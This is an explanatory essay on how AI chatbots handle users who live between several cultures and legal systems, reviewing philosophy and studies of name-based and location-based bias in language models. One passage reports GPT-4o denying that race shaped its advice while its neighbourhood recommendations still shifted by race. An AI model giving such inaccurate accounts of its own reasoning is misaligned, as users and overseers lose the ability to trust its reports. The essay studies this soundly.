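# How AI Should Treat Users Who Live Between Several Cultures and Legal Systems

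## People with more than one set of norms, and the three ways an AI can respond

Many people live under several sets of norms at once, including migrants, many of their children, travellers, and people who deal with relatives or business partners in another country. When they ask an AI system for advice, the right answer can depend on whose norms it uses. For example, a woman who grew up in Lahore and now lives in Oslo might ask a chatbot whether she must send money to her brother. Norwegian law does not oblige an adult to support a sibling. Suppose her relatives in Lahore think a sister with a salary owes help to a brother without one, while her friends in Oslo think adults should look after themselves. She may agree with her relatives, her friends, or neither. Her question has at least two answers, and a chatbot that gives only one favours one set of norms, perhaps without anyone intending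 it.

A normative community is a group whose members hold one another to shared rules of conduct. It can be a nation, a faith, a family network or a profession, and the woman in Oslo probably belongs to one of each. An answer's reference point is the community whose norms the system uses as the standard for that answer. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing a reference point for someone the system knows very little about.

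There are many of these users. *International Migrant Stock 2024* (2025), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, put the number of international migrants at 304 million in 2024, nearly double the 154 million of 1990. That is about 3.7 per cent of the world's population, according to the *World Migration Report 2026* from the UN's migration agency, IOM. The count leaves out tourists and people like a daughter born in Oslo to parents from Lahore. The question about the brother is ordinary too, since IOM expected migrants to send home 905 billion dollars in remittances in 2024. Some newcomers already ask chatbots for help with settling in. *Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (Nourian, Callis and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 60 students and interviewed 14, found that students used chatbots mostly for immediate, practical matters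 and still preferred people for the more delicate parts of adapting.

### Four situations, and what can conflict in them

A migrant is subject to host law, the law in force in the country she has moved to, whether or not she agrees with it. She also has first-hand knowledge of origin custom, the practices of the community she or her family came from, though she may know them only as they were when she left.

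A diaspora is made up of people who live outside a country or region of origin and keep ties to it, including later generations. A member of the Pakistani diaspora born in Oslo may know Lahore from summer holidays and from what her grandmother says about it. She never emigrated, and Norwegian manners may come more easily to her than Punjabi ones, but her parents may hold her to rules that her classmates have never heard of.

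A traveller visiting for a week is subject to local law from the first day, but nobody expects them to adopt local customs for life. People can also deal with each other across a border without either of them having moved. A seller in one country writes to a buyer in another, each with their own idea of what is polite or binding, and the AI system is usually talking to only one of them. These situations can combine, as they do for the woman in Oslo, a migrant whose dealings with her brother cross a border.

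The law of the host country, the customs of one or more communities, and the user's own convictions can conflict, and going against each has different consequences. Breaking the law can bring a fine or, for a non-citizen, trouble with a residence permit. Breaking a custom can lead to a quarrel, or years of silence from an uncle. If the user acts against her own convictions, nobody penalizes her, but she has to live with it. "You don't have to send anything" is true under Norwegian law but may be false under her family's customs, so an answer that doesn't separate the two will mislead her even though every word is defensible.

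Her convictions are also the hardest of the three for an outsider to discern. She might have moved partly to get away from her family's expectations, or she might hold to them more firmly now that she lives among people who don't share them. The custom isn't settled either, since families in Lahore disagree about what siblings owe each other, and some would expect the brother to pay.

### Infer, ask, ignore

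A system can respond in three ways. The first is to infer, which means guessing the user's reference point from cues in the conversation or account that hint at background, such as a name, a language, a place or a shop. If the woman mentions Lahore, or writes "brother" in Urdu, the system bases its reply on family obligation. The best argument for inferring is that people seldom state their background before asking a question, and a good human adviser fills it in without being told. Advice written for no one in particular is often useless. But a cue is evidence about a group, and what is true of the group may not be true of the person asking.

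A system can ask the user, before or along with its answer, whether her family sees this as a duty and whether she does. She is the only real authority on which norms she holds herself to, and a single question may be enough to find out. But asking can add a turn and requires her to disclose something about herself, and she may not welcome a question about her origins.

A system can also ignore these differences and give everyone the same answer. The argument for this is equal treatment, since nobody gets thinner or more old-fashioned advice because of a surname, and the company running the chatbot has no reason to record where anyone's parents came from. But the shared answer still has a reference point, such as the assumption that adult siblings are financially independent.

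A conditional answer is also useful, though it does not fit neatly under any of these three responses. It explains how the advice changes with the norms or law that apply, so the user can pick the relevant part without disclosing anything. For the woman in Oslo, it might say: "Norwegian law does not require you to support your brother. If your family treats it as a duty, a fixed monthly sum that you can afford may be easier to defend than a refusal. If you don't see it as a duty, you can tell them so, and here are some ways to say it." A wrong guess about her norms does little damage, because the other branches are still on the page. But the reply is longer, and somebody still has to decide which branches to include. It cannot list every custom, so that choice requires a little inference or a built-in default. Experiments are needed to find out which of these responses current models give,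 and courts and legislatures have had to make similar choices for centuries.

### A rule that presupposes one set of norms

The rule that AI systems should respect established norms assumes that each user has only one set of them. The rule is appealing because it stops a company in California from exporting its own morals to everyone who uses its product. It gives workable instructions for a user who has spent a whole life in one fairly uniform community, but none for the woman in Oslo, because she lives with more than one set of norms.

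A possible repair is to tell the system to respect all of a user's communities at once by recommending only what every one of them permits. The strictest community would then determine the recommendation. Her relatives do not permit her to send nothing, while her friends permit her to send money or not. Sending the money is the only course both groups permit, so the system would follow the relatives' view only because they are more demanding. Each additional community can only reduce the person's options, and if one requires what another forbids, the system has nothing left to recommend.

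Another fix is to apply the norms of the user's location, so that people in Oslo get the norms of Oslo. This is simple and, for law, mostly right. But it treats migrants' other communities as if they did not count, and it does not settle which norms apply when a conversation crosses a border. A third option is to apply the norms of whichever community the user identifies with. This may well be the best of the three, but the system would still have to infer which community that is or ask.

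A similar problem arises in the debate over cultural relativism, the view that what is right depends on the moral code of a society. In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan sets out a version in which codes vary between societies, and even between groups within one society, and a person ought, roughly, to conform to the code of their own. The multiple-membership objection concerns people who belong to two societies with different codes. If an act is obligatory for a person if and only if their society's code requires it, and only one of the two codes requires the act, then the same act is both obligatory and not obligatory for that person.

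According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism*, many critics think the most serious objection to relativism is that it implies "anything goes", so that slavery is just by the norms of a slave society. A determined relativist can accept this without embarrassment. The multiple-membership objection differs from the usual ones because it doesn't require the relativist to share the critic's horror at slavery, and relies only on the relativist's own definition and the fact that people move between societies.

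One of several replies open to relativists is that the contradiction is only apparent, because a moral verdict is incomplete until someone names the code. "Obligatory by the code of her family" and "not obligatory by the code of her friends" can both be true, just as it can be noon in one city and four o'clock in another. This removes the contradiction but does not answer her question, since she already knew that the codes differed and wanted to know what to do.

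Relativists can instead add a rule that selects one code. Gilbert Harman, one of relativism's best-known defenders, tied moral obligations to the tacit agreements a person has entered into with others, which makes the person's own commitments matter more than where they live. That helps with someone who has plainly left one community for another, but less with someone who has entered into two such agreements and means to keep both. A critic will also ask where the selecting rule comes from. If it belongs to one of the two codes, it begs the question, and if it stands above both, at least one norm is not relative.

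Or they can accept the result. On this view, a person who belongs to two societies really does have conflicting duties, and a theory that removed the conflict would misdescribe her situation. She may, after all, feel both that she ought to do something and that she needn't. The drawback is that the theory then gives the least guidance where people most want it.

An AI system can adapt its advice without accepting any of this as a theory of ethics. It might adapt simply because the decision is the user's. But the replies also work quite well as designs for an AI's answers. The conditional answer applies the "name the code" reply in practice, and that reply's weakness matters less here because an adviser, unlike a moral theory, may properly lay out the options and leave the choice to the user.

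### Does it matter that migrants chose to move?

Choosing a reference point would be easier if one community had the better claim on a migrant. The political philosopher Will Kymlicka's influential argument in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) bears on this by distinguishing two kinds of minority. National minorities, such as the Québécois or the Maori, governed themselves on their own territory until a larger state absorbed them, and he argues that they can claim self-government. Immigrant groups, which formed when individuals and families moved, can claim what he calls polyethnic rights. These are adjustments within the host society's institutions, such as exempting Sikhs from motorcycle-helmet rules.

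The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiculturalism* (2010) reconstructs the argument for this distinction as one about luck. People need a culture of their own to have meaningful options, and members of minorities have less access to theirs than the majority has. Justice requires a society to make up for disadvantages that people did not choose, but not for those that follow from their own decisions. National minorities did not choose their position, whereas immigrants gave up access to their native culture by choosing to migrate. Immigrants are owed fair terms of integration and may keep their traditions, but they cannot expect the host country to recreate the society they left.

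Kymlicka was writing about what states owe to groups, which is a much larger matter than a chatbot's reply to one woman. Still, his argument would suggest that an AI should by default use the host country's norms as the reference point for migrants and accommodate the customs of their country of origin.

Kukathas (1997), in *Multiculturalism as Fairness*, replies that this argument relies too heavily on choice. Refugees flee, children almost always go where their parents take them, and spouses, usually wives, often have no real say. If people driven out by poverty also count as involuntary migrants, such migrants may be the majority. The distinction becomes even less clear over time. Kukathas points to the Indians of Fiji, whose ancestral homeland is now largely foreign to them, so they cannot be said to have given up a culture by choosing to leave it. Kymlicka admits that some cases are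 unclear, but for an AI system most of them are. The woman in Oslo may have come for a job, to join a husband, or as a refugee, and the word "Lahore" in her message is compatible with all three.

This reply does not affect another part of Kymlicka's theory, which is more useful here. Kymlicka argues that a state cannot treat cultures with "benign neglect", favouring none of them. A state has to run its schools in some language and close its offices on some days, and public holidays in Western countries mostly follow the Christian calendar. A chatbot that ignores users' backgrounds is in much the same position. Even if its makers have it give everyone the same answer, that answer will still assume something about what brothers and sisters owe each other.

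### How people combine two cultures

So far we have treated the woman as simply belonging to two communities. Psychologists have studied how people respond to having two cultures, and the standard starting point is the model of acculturation by John Berry, a Canadian cross-cultural psychologist. Acculturation is the change that follows when people from different cultures come into lasting contact. Berry classifies people's responses by whether they want to keep their original culture and identity, and whether they want regular contact with the wider society. People who want both follow a strategy of integration. In assimilation, people give up their original culture and seek contact with the wider society, while in separation they keep their culture and avoid that contact. Berry calls having neither marginalisation, which is often less a strategy than a result of being excluded by both sides.

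The same message about the brother could come from a person in any of these positions. If she has integrated, she may want a way to help that leaves her own household budget intact. If she has assimilated, she may want a decent way to say no. If she has kept mainly to Pakistani circles, she may take the duty for granted and want to know how much is usual. An AI can't tell which is true from her name or where she lives. Berry also allowed that one person can follow different strategies in different parts of life, typically keeping more of the original culture at home and in the family than at work. This makes it doubtful that one label can describe a user.

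In *Muslim Integration into Western Cultures* (2012), Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart used World Values Survey data to compare Muslim migrants in Western countries with the populations of twenty mainly Muslim countries and twenty-two Western ones. On average, the migrants' basic social values fell roughly midway between those of the two groups of countries. Norris and Inglehart concluded that migrants gradually absorb much of the host culture. The comparison cannot fully establish that, because people who emigrate may have differed from their neighbours before they left.

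The midpoint is also an average, and several different populations would produce it. Every migrant might hold views halfway between those of the two countries. Half might hold the views common in the origin country and half those common in the host country. Or each migrant might be close to the origin country on family and to the host country on another subject, such as politics. A chatbot that gave every migrant a compromise between the norms of Lahore and Oslo would suit only the first of these populations.

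A person may also shift between two cultural ways of thinking depending on the situation, which psychologists call frame switching. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Ying-yi Hong and colleagues, whose article *Multicultural Minds* (2000) built on experiments they had published in 1997. They worked with students in Hong Kong, which was then just leaving British rule, and assumed the students had absorbed both Chinese and Western culture. The students saw pictures of Chinese icons such as the Great Wall, American icons such as Mickey Mouse, or neutral scenes. They then looked at a picture of one fish swimming ahead of a group and judged why it was there. An internal explanation is that the fish is leading the others, and an external one is that they are chasing it. Earlier work had found internal explanations more common among Americans and external ones more common among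 Chinese people.

The pictures seemed to affect the students' answers. In one of the 1997 experiments, 52 per cent of the students who had seen Chinese icons gave an internal explanation, compared with 72 per cent of those who had seen neutral pictures and 84 per cent of those who had seen American icons. If the pictures caused this difference, eight of them were enough to bring one culture or the other to the front of similar students' minds.

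The replication record is poor, or at best divided. In *Are Hong Kongese still bicultural?*, Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales (2025) ran six experiments with 2,671 participants in total, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not adjust the main hypotheses to fit the data. They tried the original pictures and then newer ones, students and then people over thirty, materials in English and in Chinese, and a fish that stood out more clearly from its group, but none of the six experiments replicated the original effects. Those effects were 0.38 and 0.72 standard deviations on the two measures. The pooled effects in the replications were both about 0.04, in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

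Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales do not think the original result was a fluke, because teams that included researchers from the 2000 article reproduced it in studies in the early 2000s. They think it more likely that Hong Kong has changed and Chinese identity there has weakened, though they call this speculative. They also mention that some of the pictures may be dated, since young people in Hong Kong may no longer know who Mr. Bean is. These explanations are possible, but exaggerated early results would also explain why small early experiments found large effects and large later ones found none.

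In the same year, *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite. The team found the effect in 107 students in Hong Kong and 272 on the mainland, but saw no sign of it in 258 older mainlanders born before China began opening to foreign business in 1978. Including the older group was useful because people with little exposure to American culture should not switch, and earlier researchers had seldom checked this. But the team did not register its plans in advance. Its Hong Kong effect, about 1.5 standard deviations between the American and Chinese pictures, is several times the original one, which is more a reason for caution than for confidence. Participants also had to name the country that each icon stood for, so some may have guessed the experiment's purpose. On balance, the six registered experiments deserve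 more weight, at least for Hong Kong today.

People who switch don't all seem to do it in the same way. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Martin and Shao (2016) in which people who came to a second culture later in life gave more external explanations after Chinese pictures than after Australian ones, while those who had grown up in two cultures, or had migrated young, answered alike after both. Martin and Shao suggest that early mixing produces one blended outlook instead of two separate ones. If so, a woman who moved to Norway as an adult would have two outlooks, while her Oslo-born daughter would have one blended outlook. The Hong Kong students don't fit this explanation well, because they too met both cultures young. A reminder of a culture can also push people away from it. According to Kobayashi and Madrid-Morales, Ng and colleagues (2016) found that Chinese pictures lowered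 self-esteem, as the theory predicted, in people with a strong Chinese sense of self, and raised it in people with a weak one.

We shouldn't conclude much from the fish experiments. Explaining why a fish swims in front is very different from deciding what one owes a brother, and nobody in these experiments was asking for advice. So a chatbot has no good basis for treating a switch into Urdu as a switch of moral outlook, since the user may just find Urdu quicker to type.

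The case for variation by subject rests on Berry's observation about home and work, and more simply on the different things one person needs to know, so it does not depend on priming. When the woman in Oslo asks how to declare a bank transfer, she needs Norwegian law, whatever she feels about Lahore. If she asks an hour later how to tell her mother that the payments will stop, her mother's customs matter. Whether she ought to feel guilty about it is for her to judge by her own convictions, which may have changed since she last sent money. The right reference point for one person can therefore differ between subjects and from one moment to the next. A profile that recorded her once as "Pakistani" or "Norwegian" would supply the wrong one for some of these questions, even if she had filled in the form herself.

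## What a first name changes in a chatbot's answer

Many people give a chatbot their first name when they paste in a CV or a signed letter they want corrected, and some chatbots keep the name for later conversations. The effect of a name is easy to study because a researcher can change the name and keep the rest of the conversation the same.

In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how much a user's name shifts a chatbot's advice about customs. They took 30 popular first names, half male and half female, from each of 30 countries, for a total of 900. They asked about food and drink, clothing, and traditions and rituals, with questions such as "What kind of soups can I try?" and "What color should I wear to a wedding?" None of the questions mentioned a country. Four language models answered them both without a name and after an instruction that began "My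 name is", followed by one of the 900 names.

Another language model then checked about 360,000 replies for signs that they favoured a particular country. A reply that opened with miso soup and continued with similar Japanese dishes counted as favouring Japan, while one that suggested soups from around the world did not count as favouring any country.

Models favour some countries even when they have no name to go on. Without names, the replies leaned towards the United States, Türkiye, China and Italy, among others. Pawar and colleagues therefore subtracted this default from the result with names:

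*adjusted bias = (share of replies favouring a country when the prompt has a name from that country) − (share favouring it when the prompt has no name)*

For clothing questions, the average share rose from 0.001 without names to 0.05 with them, an adjusted bias of 0.049. A name added about five replies in every hundred that favoured the country it came from. The March 2025 preprint by Pawar and colleagues gave 0.071 and 0.121 for the same comparison, a difference of 0.050. The difference is safer to quote than the relative increase because it is almost the same in both versions, whereas the relative increase is fifty-fold in the final version and 70 per cent in the preprint.

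The figure for traditions and rituals rises from 0.061 to 0.098 in both the preprint and the final version. These two numbers may be left over from the preprint, because they are hard to reconcile with the overall defaults in the final version, which are between 0.009 and 0.018 for each model.

The effects differed widely between countries, which the averages don't show. They were strongest for Japan, Korea, India and the United States, with values between 0.2 and 0.35, and Russian names also had a marked effect in several models. For Swiss, Canadian and Swedish names, the adjusted bias was negative in some models, so a Swedish name led to fewer Swedish suggestions than no name at all. The preprint listed Ireland, Brazil and the Philippines as the countries with weak effects, and the final version still lists them in its conclusion but not in its results section.

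Of the models tested, Mistral-Nemo, from the French company Mistral, leaned least towards any country when given no name, and its answers changed most when it was given one. Names had less effect on the answers of Aya, from the Canadian company Cohere, and a small DeepSeek model. Pawar and colleagues also ran a smaller test on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with 15 names per country, and found strong effects for Japanese, Korean, Indian and Turkish names.

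Two doctoral students labelled 300 replies by hand, and the automatic judge's labels matched theirs on 91 per cent. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because replies that favour one country are rare. If only five replies in a hundred do so, a judge that always answered "no" would be right 95 per cent of the time. Pawar and colleagues also chose the judge's instructions by trying seven versions on those same 300 replies, which probably inflates the agreement a little. Subtracting the rate without names from the rate with names helps, because the judge's false alarms cancel out if they are about as common in both cases.

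I would worry more about the questions, if the aim is to learn what happens when a user asks something neutral.

Nine of the 14 clothing questions contain the word "tradition" or "traditional". When someone asks for a traditional outfit, the name is the model's only hint about which tradition they mean. Pawar and colleagues found that when the prompt included a name, questions with the word "tradition" drew far more country-specific replies than other questions. The clothing result is therefore mostly about requests for something traditional, and is weaker evidence of how a name affects ordinary requests, such as one for a winter coat.

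### Stored names in ordinary conversations

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied how users' names affect ChatGPT's answers across the full range of its use. They found that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats, and that the name was the most common item in its memory. Stored names matter because a user may have typed hers months ago for some other purpose, and nothing in today's conversation reminds her that the model still has it.

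Researchers took the first messages of real chats and generated new replies to them with different first names stored for the user. In one example from a public dataset, the user asks for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. About half of the replies were about early childhood education when the stored name was Ashley, compared with 5 per cent when it was Anthony.

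The team then gave GPT-4o pairs of replies, without showing which name had produced which, and asked whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype. The score is the share of pairs that fitted a stereotype minus the share that fitted it in reverse. The subtraction corrects for pairs that fit by chance, so the score is zero if names make no difference.

For GPT-4o-mini, harmful gender stereotypes averaged less than 1 per cent in each of nine domains, and across 100,000 chats the team found no significant difference in the quality of replies by gender or race. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes. The training that models receive after learning to predict text cut the rates to roughly a fifth. Stereotype scores for race were lower than those for gender but less reliable, because the judge's ratings correlated with people's at 0.86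 for gender and only 0.34 for comparisons of Hispanic and White names.

These results are compatible with those of Pawar and colleagues, because the two teams counted different things. Pawar and colleagues would count suggesting a sari to a user with an Indian name as favouring India, but few people would call it a harmful stereotype. Eloundou and colleagues also sorted names into four American racial groups, and their Asian group includes Vietnamese, Indian and Korean names. If a model gave Indian advice to Lakshmi and Korean advice to Eun, a comparison of Asian with White names could easily miss the difference. Together, the studies suggest that a user's name seldom caused harm in an ordinary chat with these models, but often changed advice about customs.

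### What newer tests show

The models in both studies are now outdated. Pawar and colleagues used mostly small models from 2024, and the newest models in the OpenAI study, o1-preview and o1-mini, also date from 2024.

*Yuki Gets Sushi, David Gets Steak?* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models. Each played a restaurant manager and picked one dish from a menu of 780 for a customer, given only the customer's first name. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 24.7 per cent of the dishes for typically White names exceeded 600 calories, compared with 35.7 per cent for typically Hispanic names. When the researchers switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, the figures were 45.7 and 57.5 per cent. Reasoning led to lighter meals for both groups but left a gap of about 11 points. The set-up probably exaggerates the effect of a name, since the model had to choose a single dish and had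 no other information about the customer.

OpenAI still uses its own test. The GPT-5.5 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, reports results on more than 600 prompts chosen because they had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1. But this test compares only male and female names, so it can't show whether the model treats a user named Takashi as Japanese. None of these newer tests repeats the questions about customs, so the figure of five extra replies in a hundred should not be quoted as a fact about today's chatbots.

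### Why names mislead most about migrants and their families

Parents choose a first name, so it may be a poor guide to how the person lives. A Korean name and Korean customs usually go together for a user who has always lived in Seoul, but migrants and people from mixed families may have one without the other.

A name can mislead a chatbot about a user's culture. A girl born in Korea and adopted by a Norwegian couple may keep her Korean name and know no more about Korean weddings than her classmates do. A woman born in Oslo may have the same name as her grandmother in Lahore without following her grandmother's customs. Marriage mostly changes surnames, which Pawar and colleagues did not test, but a chatbot may see those too. A woman from Bergen who becomes Mrs Khan when she marries did not have a Pakistani upbringing, though she may now have questions about Pakistani in-laws. Some immigrants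 adopt a common Western name, as Pawar and colleagues note in their preprint, and a model that relies on names will then miss a background that the user might want it to consider.

Many names are common in several countries. Among the replies to users named Maria, 11.5 per cent favoured Mexico, 9 per cent Italy, 4.7 per cent Spain and 0.8 per cent Portugal. For Ali, Türkiye came first with 7.3 per cent, followed by Iran, Morocco and Egypt. A man named Ali who grew up in Oslo with parents from Lahore fits none of these four countries. Pawar and colleagues use the term "flattening" for treating one country's customs as those of everyone who shares a name.

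The script in which a user writes a name can change a chatbot's answer. In *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, to predict how well a named student would do in a mathematics competition and to rate the student's authenticity. They used 45,000 full names from nine ethnic groups, with prompts in English, Chinese and Thai. When the prompt was in Thai, GPT-4o-mini ranked Chinese names first in mathematics if they were written in Latin letters, but sixth if they were written in Thai script. It ranked Thai names last for authenticity when the prompt was in English, and first when both the prompt and the name were in Thai. DeepSeek's mathematics rankings changed little, and Chinese names always came first.

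Scoring a stranger on a name alone is an odd task, very different from advising a user, and rankings exaggerate small gaps. Still, many migrants write their names in one script for the tax office and another with family, so a model that reacts to script could treat the same person differently depending on which one they use.

### Is a name fair evidence?

One can defend the use of names because they are evidence, though imperfect, and people rely on them all the time. A travel agent who meets a customer named Takashi may mention a Japanese restaurant, and Takashi may be pleased. On this view, a chatbot shouldn't ignore information that a sensible person would use.

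Names carry information. Wei and colleagues found that models could match first names to the expected American racial group with 93 to 99 per cent accuracy, although the researchers had picked names with strong associations. Some flattening may also be a sensible guess based on population. Mexico has about twelve times as many people as Portugal, so it is the likelier guess for a model that knows only the name Maria. But population does not explain the whole pattern. Replies to users named Mark favoured Ireland about three times as often as Canada, which has roughly eight times as many people as Ireland. Perhaps models find Irish customs easier to recognise. Even a guess that is right on average is wrong for the same people every time, so a Portuguese Maria would keep getting Mexican suggestions.

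A bigger problem is that even a correct guess about a user's heritage doesn't establish which customs they want advice on. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 out of 100 users in Oslo with a certain name have Pakistani heritage, and that 40 per cent of those 90 want advice on Pakistani customs when they ask what to wear to a wedding. Then only 36 of the 100 have Pakistani heritage and want the Pakistani answer, although the guess about heritage is right for 90. Both shares would be much higher in Lahore, but there the chatbot could usually rely on the user's location instead of their name.

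The answers to many questions also depend on someone else's heritage rather than the user's, and the user's name is poor evidence of that. What colour to wear to a wedding depends mainly on who is getting married, and how to greet someone respectfully depends on the person being greeted.

The comparison with people supports the defence less than it seems to. Pawar and colleagues point out that people who meet usually have other cues, which a chatbot may lack. They also cite field experiments in which people with ethnically distinctive names received fewer opportunities, so human practice is a poor standard to copy. Takashi can also tell what the travel agent has guessed, and can reply that he grew up in Bergen and would like a pizza. When a chatbot uses a stored name, the user may not know that it has guessed anything.

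Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) studied this lack of openness in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, using signs of race other than names. They sent seven models about 120,000 made-up requests for advice on American universities and neighbourhoods. Some users stated their race, some only mentioned things associated with a racial group or wrote in a dialect, and some gave no hint. The recommendations changed a lot when users stated their race, less but consistently when they mentioned associated things, and little or not at all when they wrote in a dialect.

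The researchers then asked each model whether race had influenced its advice. When GPT-4o did not acknowledge any influence, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users were still 15.9 per cent Black on average, compared with 12.5 per cent when the request contained no hint of race. This need not be deceit, because a model's explanation of an answer is not a record of what produced it. But users can't find out whether race influenced the advice by asking the model.

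Kantharuban and colleagues also provide the best argument against ignoring background altogether. White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal theirs to get advice that took it into account, so the default already suited white users better. But they cite redlining, the practice of denying housing and services to minorities outside certain areas, as a reason not to let a model steer people towards neighbourhoods by race. They conclude that models should tell users when identity has shaped an answer and let them control it.

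A user's correction helps only if it changes the model's assumption. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) found that models also infer a user's identity from stereotypical cues, and that for several groups the inference persisted even after the user had stated a different identity. Adjusting the model's internal representation of the user largely fixed this, but ordinary users can't do that. A model uses such cues unfairly when it gives them more weight than what the user says about herself.

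The defence does justify using a name to add a suggestion that the standard answer would have left out, provided that the other suggestions stay and the user's own words take priority. A name is a poor reason to replace the whole answer, especially when the question is personal. An unwanted soup recipe does the user no harm. But Pawar and colleagues' list also includes a question about which values to instil in one's children, which parents who have moved between countries may have thought about for years without settling.

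## When a model works out where the user is from

An ordinary conversation may contain several cues besides a first name, such as a postcode, a shop or the way the user writes a date, and a model that combines them can often tell which country the user comes from. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) measured separately whether models make this inference and whether they use it in their answers.

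They asked about temperature, distance, speed, room size and price because most countries have standard units for these, so an answer can be right or wrong. They also considered units relatively safe to adapt, but warned that tailoring answers to a user's culture more broadly can reinforce stereotypes and miss nuances, for instance when the user has two cultures.

### Guessing the country and choosing the unit

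The CAPRI dataset contains 4,992 short conversations about pictures, with users from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US. In one example, a user contacts customer support about a thermometer marked in both Fahrenheit and Celsius, gives a name and phone number, and asks what the temperature is. The American user is James, the Chinese user Zhang Wei and the French user Antoine, each with a phone number in the national format. The rest of the conversation is the same. If the thermometer shows 40 °C, the expected answer is 40 °C for Antoine and 104 °F for James.

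Each conversation comes in six versions. One contains only the final question, and another is a full conversation with neutral phrases in place of the cues. A third stops after the first cue, a fourth stops after the second, and a fifth includes both cues and continues to the end. In the last, the user says "I am from France" and gives no other cue.

The models had two separate tasks, naming the user's country and answering the question about the picture. Only the unit counted in the second task, so a model could misread the thermometer and still be marked correct.

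Without cues, the models almost never named the intended country. One cue raised their accuracy to about 80 per cent, and two made it almost perfect. They used the right units 30 to 60 per cent of the time without cues, but this accuracy rose much more slowly as cues were added, and with both cues it was still lower than their accuracy on countries. A model could identify Antoine as French and still answer him in Fahrenheit, even though the prompt told it to suit the answer to the user's cultural background, which few real users would think to request.

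The models did much better when the researchers told them to work out the user's background before answering. They then chose the right units at least as often as they guessed the right country. Reasoning without that instruction also helped, but less. Small models gained the least. The largest Gemma model explicitly reasoned from the country to the unit in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent for the smallest.

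So the larger models mostly had the facts but failed to connect them. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) reported something similar in older models. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but it correctly answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan. Stating the country usually raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. It also made the models' stories more alike and more stereotyped, so users who say where they live may get more clichés along with more accurate facts.

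Reasoning in steps also requires extra computation, and *On Generalization across Measurement Systems* (Bui et al., 2025) points out that this burden falls on users whose units are rare in the training data.

There are two reasons not to read too much into the size of CAPRI's gap. First, Miao and colleagues tested small or fast models, such as Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and stronger ones that reason by default may do better. Second, the unit scores are hard to interpret because most of the ten countries are fully metric. A chatbot that always answered in metric units and US dollars would have been right in about 74 per cent of the conversations about units, better than any of the tested models did without cues. Giving everyone the same answer works well when most users share a convention, but it works badly for prices, because dollars are wrong for nine of the ten countries.

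A cue can also change an answer without making it suit the user any better. When Miao and colleagues showed Gemini ten clocks and asked for the time of day, adding one cue changed an answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the cue had nearly the same effect for everyone.

### What models assume when they have no cue

When the models were given only the final question, they mostly declined to name a country. When they did name one, it was usually the United States. The larger Qwen model named the United States 94 per cent of the time, while the smaller one declined. Yet the same models preferred metric units, which the US does not use, and gave prices in dollars. A user who reveals nothing may be given a room's size in square metres and the price of its chairs in dollars, a combination that is standard in none of the ten countries.

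Defaults matter more when the question is about law. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in 12 languages on 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the legal drinking age, without saying where the user was. In languages other than English, 50 per cent of replies included the American answer. The figure would have been 26 per cent if the models had favoured no country, since some countries share the American answer.

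Often the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one, which is clumsy but still gives the user what she needs. In 6.5 per cent of replies, the American answer replaced the local one. Among countries that share a language, models also favoured the more populous ones, so answers were poor for New Zealand in English and for Honduras in Spanish. Correcting that bias would not help a migrant in Oslo who asks a legal question in Spanish, because she needs Norwegian law.

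A model that defaults to one country's information does less damage if it tells the user. *WildSEEK* (2026), a benchmark for information-seeking questions, penalises replies that default to American information when the user's country is unknown, unless they prominently label it as American or prompt the user to check local rules.

### A formula for an uncertain guess

Miao and colleagues also give a formula for what a model should ideally do when it is unsure of the user's background:

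*P(y | X) = Σ P(y | X, B) × P(B | X)*

Here *X* is the conversation, *B* is a possible background and *y* is a possible answer. *P(B | X)* is the probability that the user has that background, given the conversation. *P(y | X, B)* is the probability of the answer, given the conversation and that background. The model multiplies these two probabilities for each background and adds up the results.

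Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cues make it 70 per cent likely that a user is from Iran and 30 per cent likely that she is from the US. The probability of a Celsius answer is then:

| Country | Probability that the user is from there | Probability of Celsius if she is | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.665 |
| United States | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.695 |

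Celsius has a probability of about 70 per cent and Fahrenheit 30, but the chatbot has to send one reply. If it always picks the likelier unit, every user with these cues gets Celsius, including the three in ten who are American. If it picks at random in these proportions, an Iranian user gets Fahrenheit about three times in ten. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises a similar objection to training models on majority ratings, because keeping only the winning answer discards others that may be valid in another culture.

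For a user with one background, the formula is the standard way to handle uncertainty. It doesn't work for someone who is both Iranian and Canadian, because *B* can only be one country. A model might give Iran and Canada 50 per cent each, but it would do the same if it had no idea which of the two she came from. Another cue could resolve that uncertainty, but if she is both, no cue can determine *B*, not even her saying so, because no single country is correct.

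The formula averages probabilities and never blends the answers. But many norms are numbers, and a system that assigns similar probabilities to two of them could easily give the midpoint. Suppose this user asks what time to invite people for dinner, and her relatives expect nine o'clock while her colleagues expect six. The right time depends on who is coming, and half past seven is too early for the relatives and too late for the colleagues.

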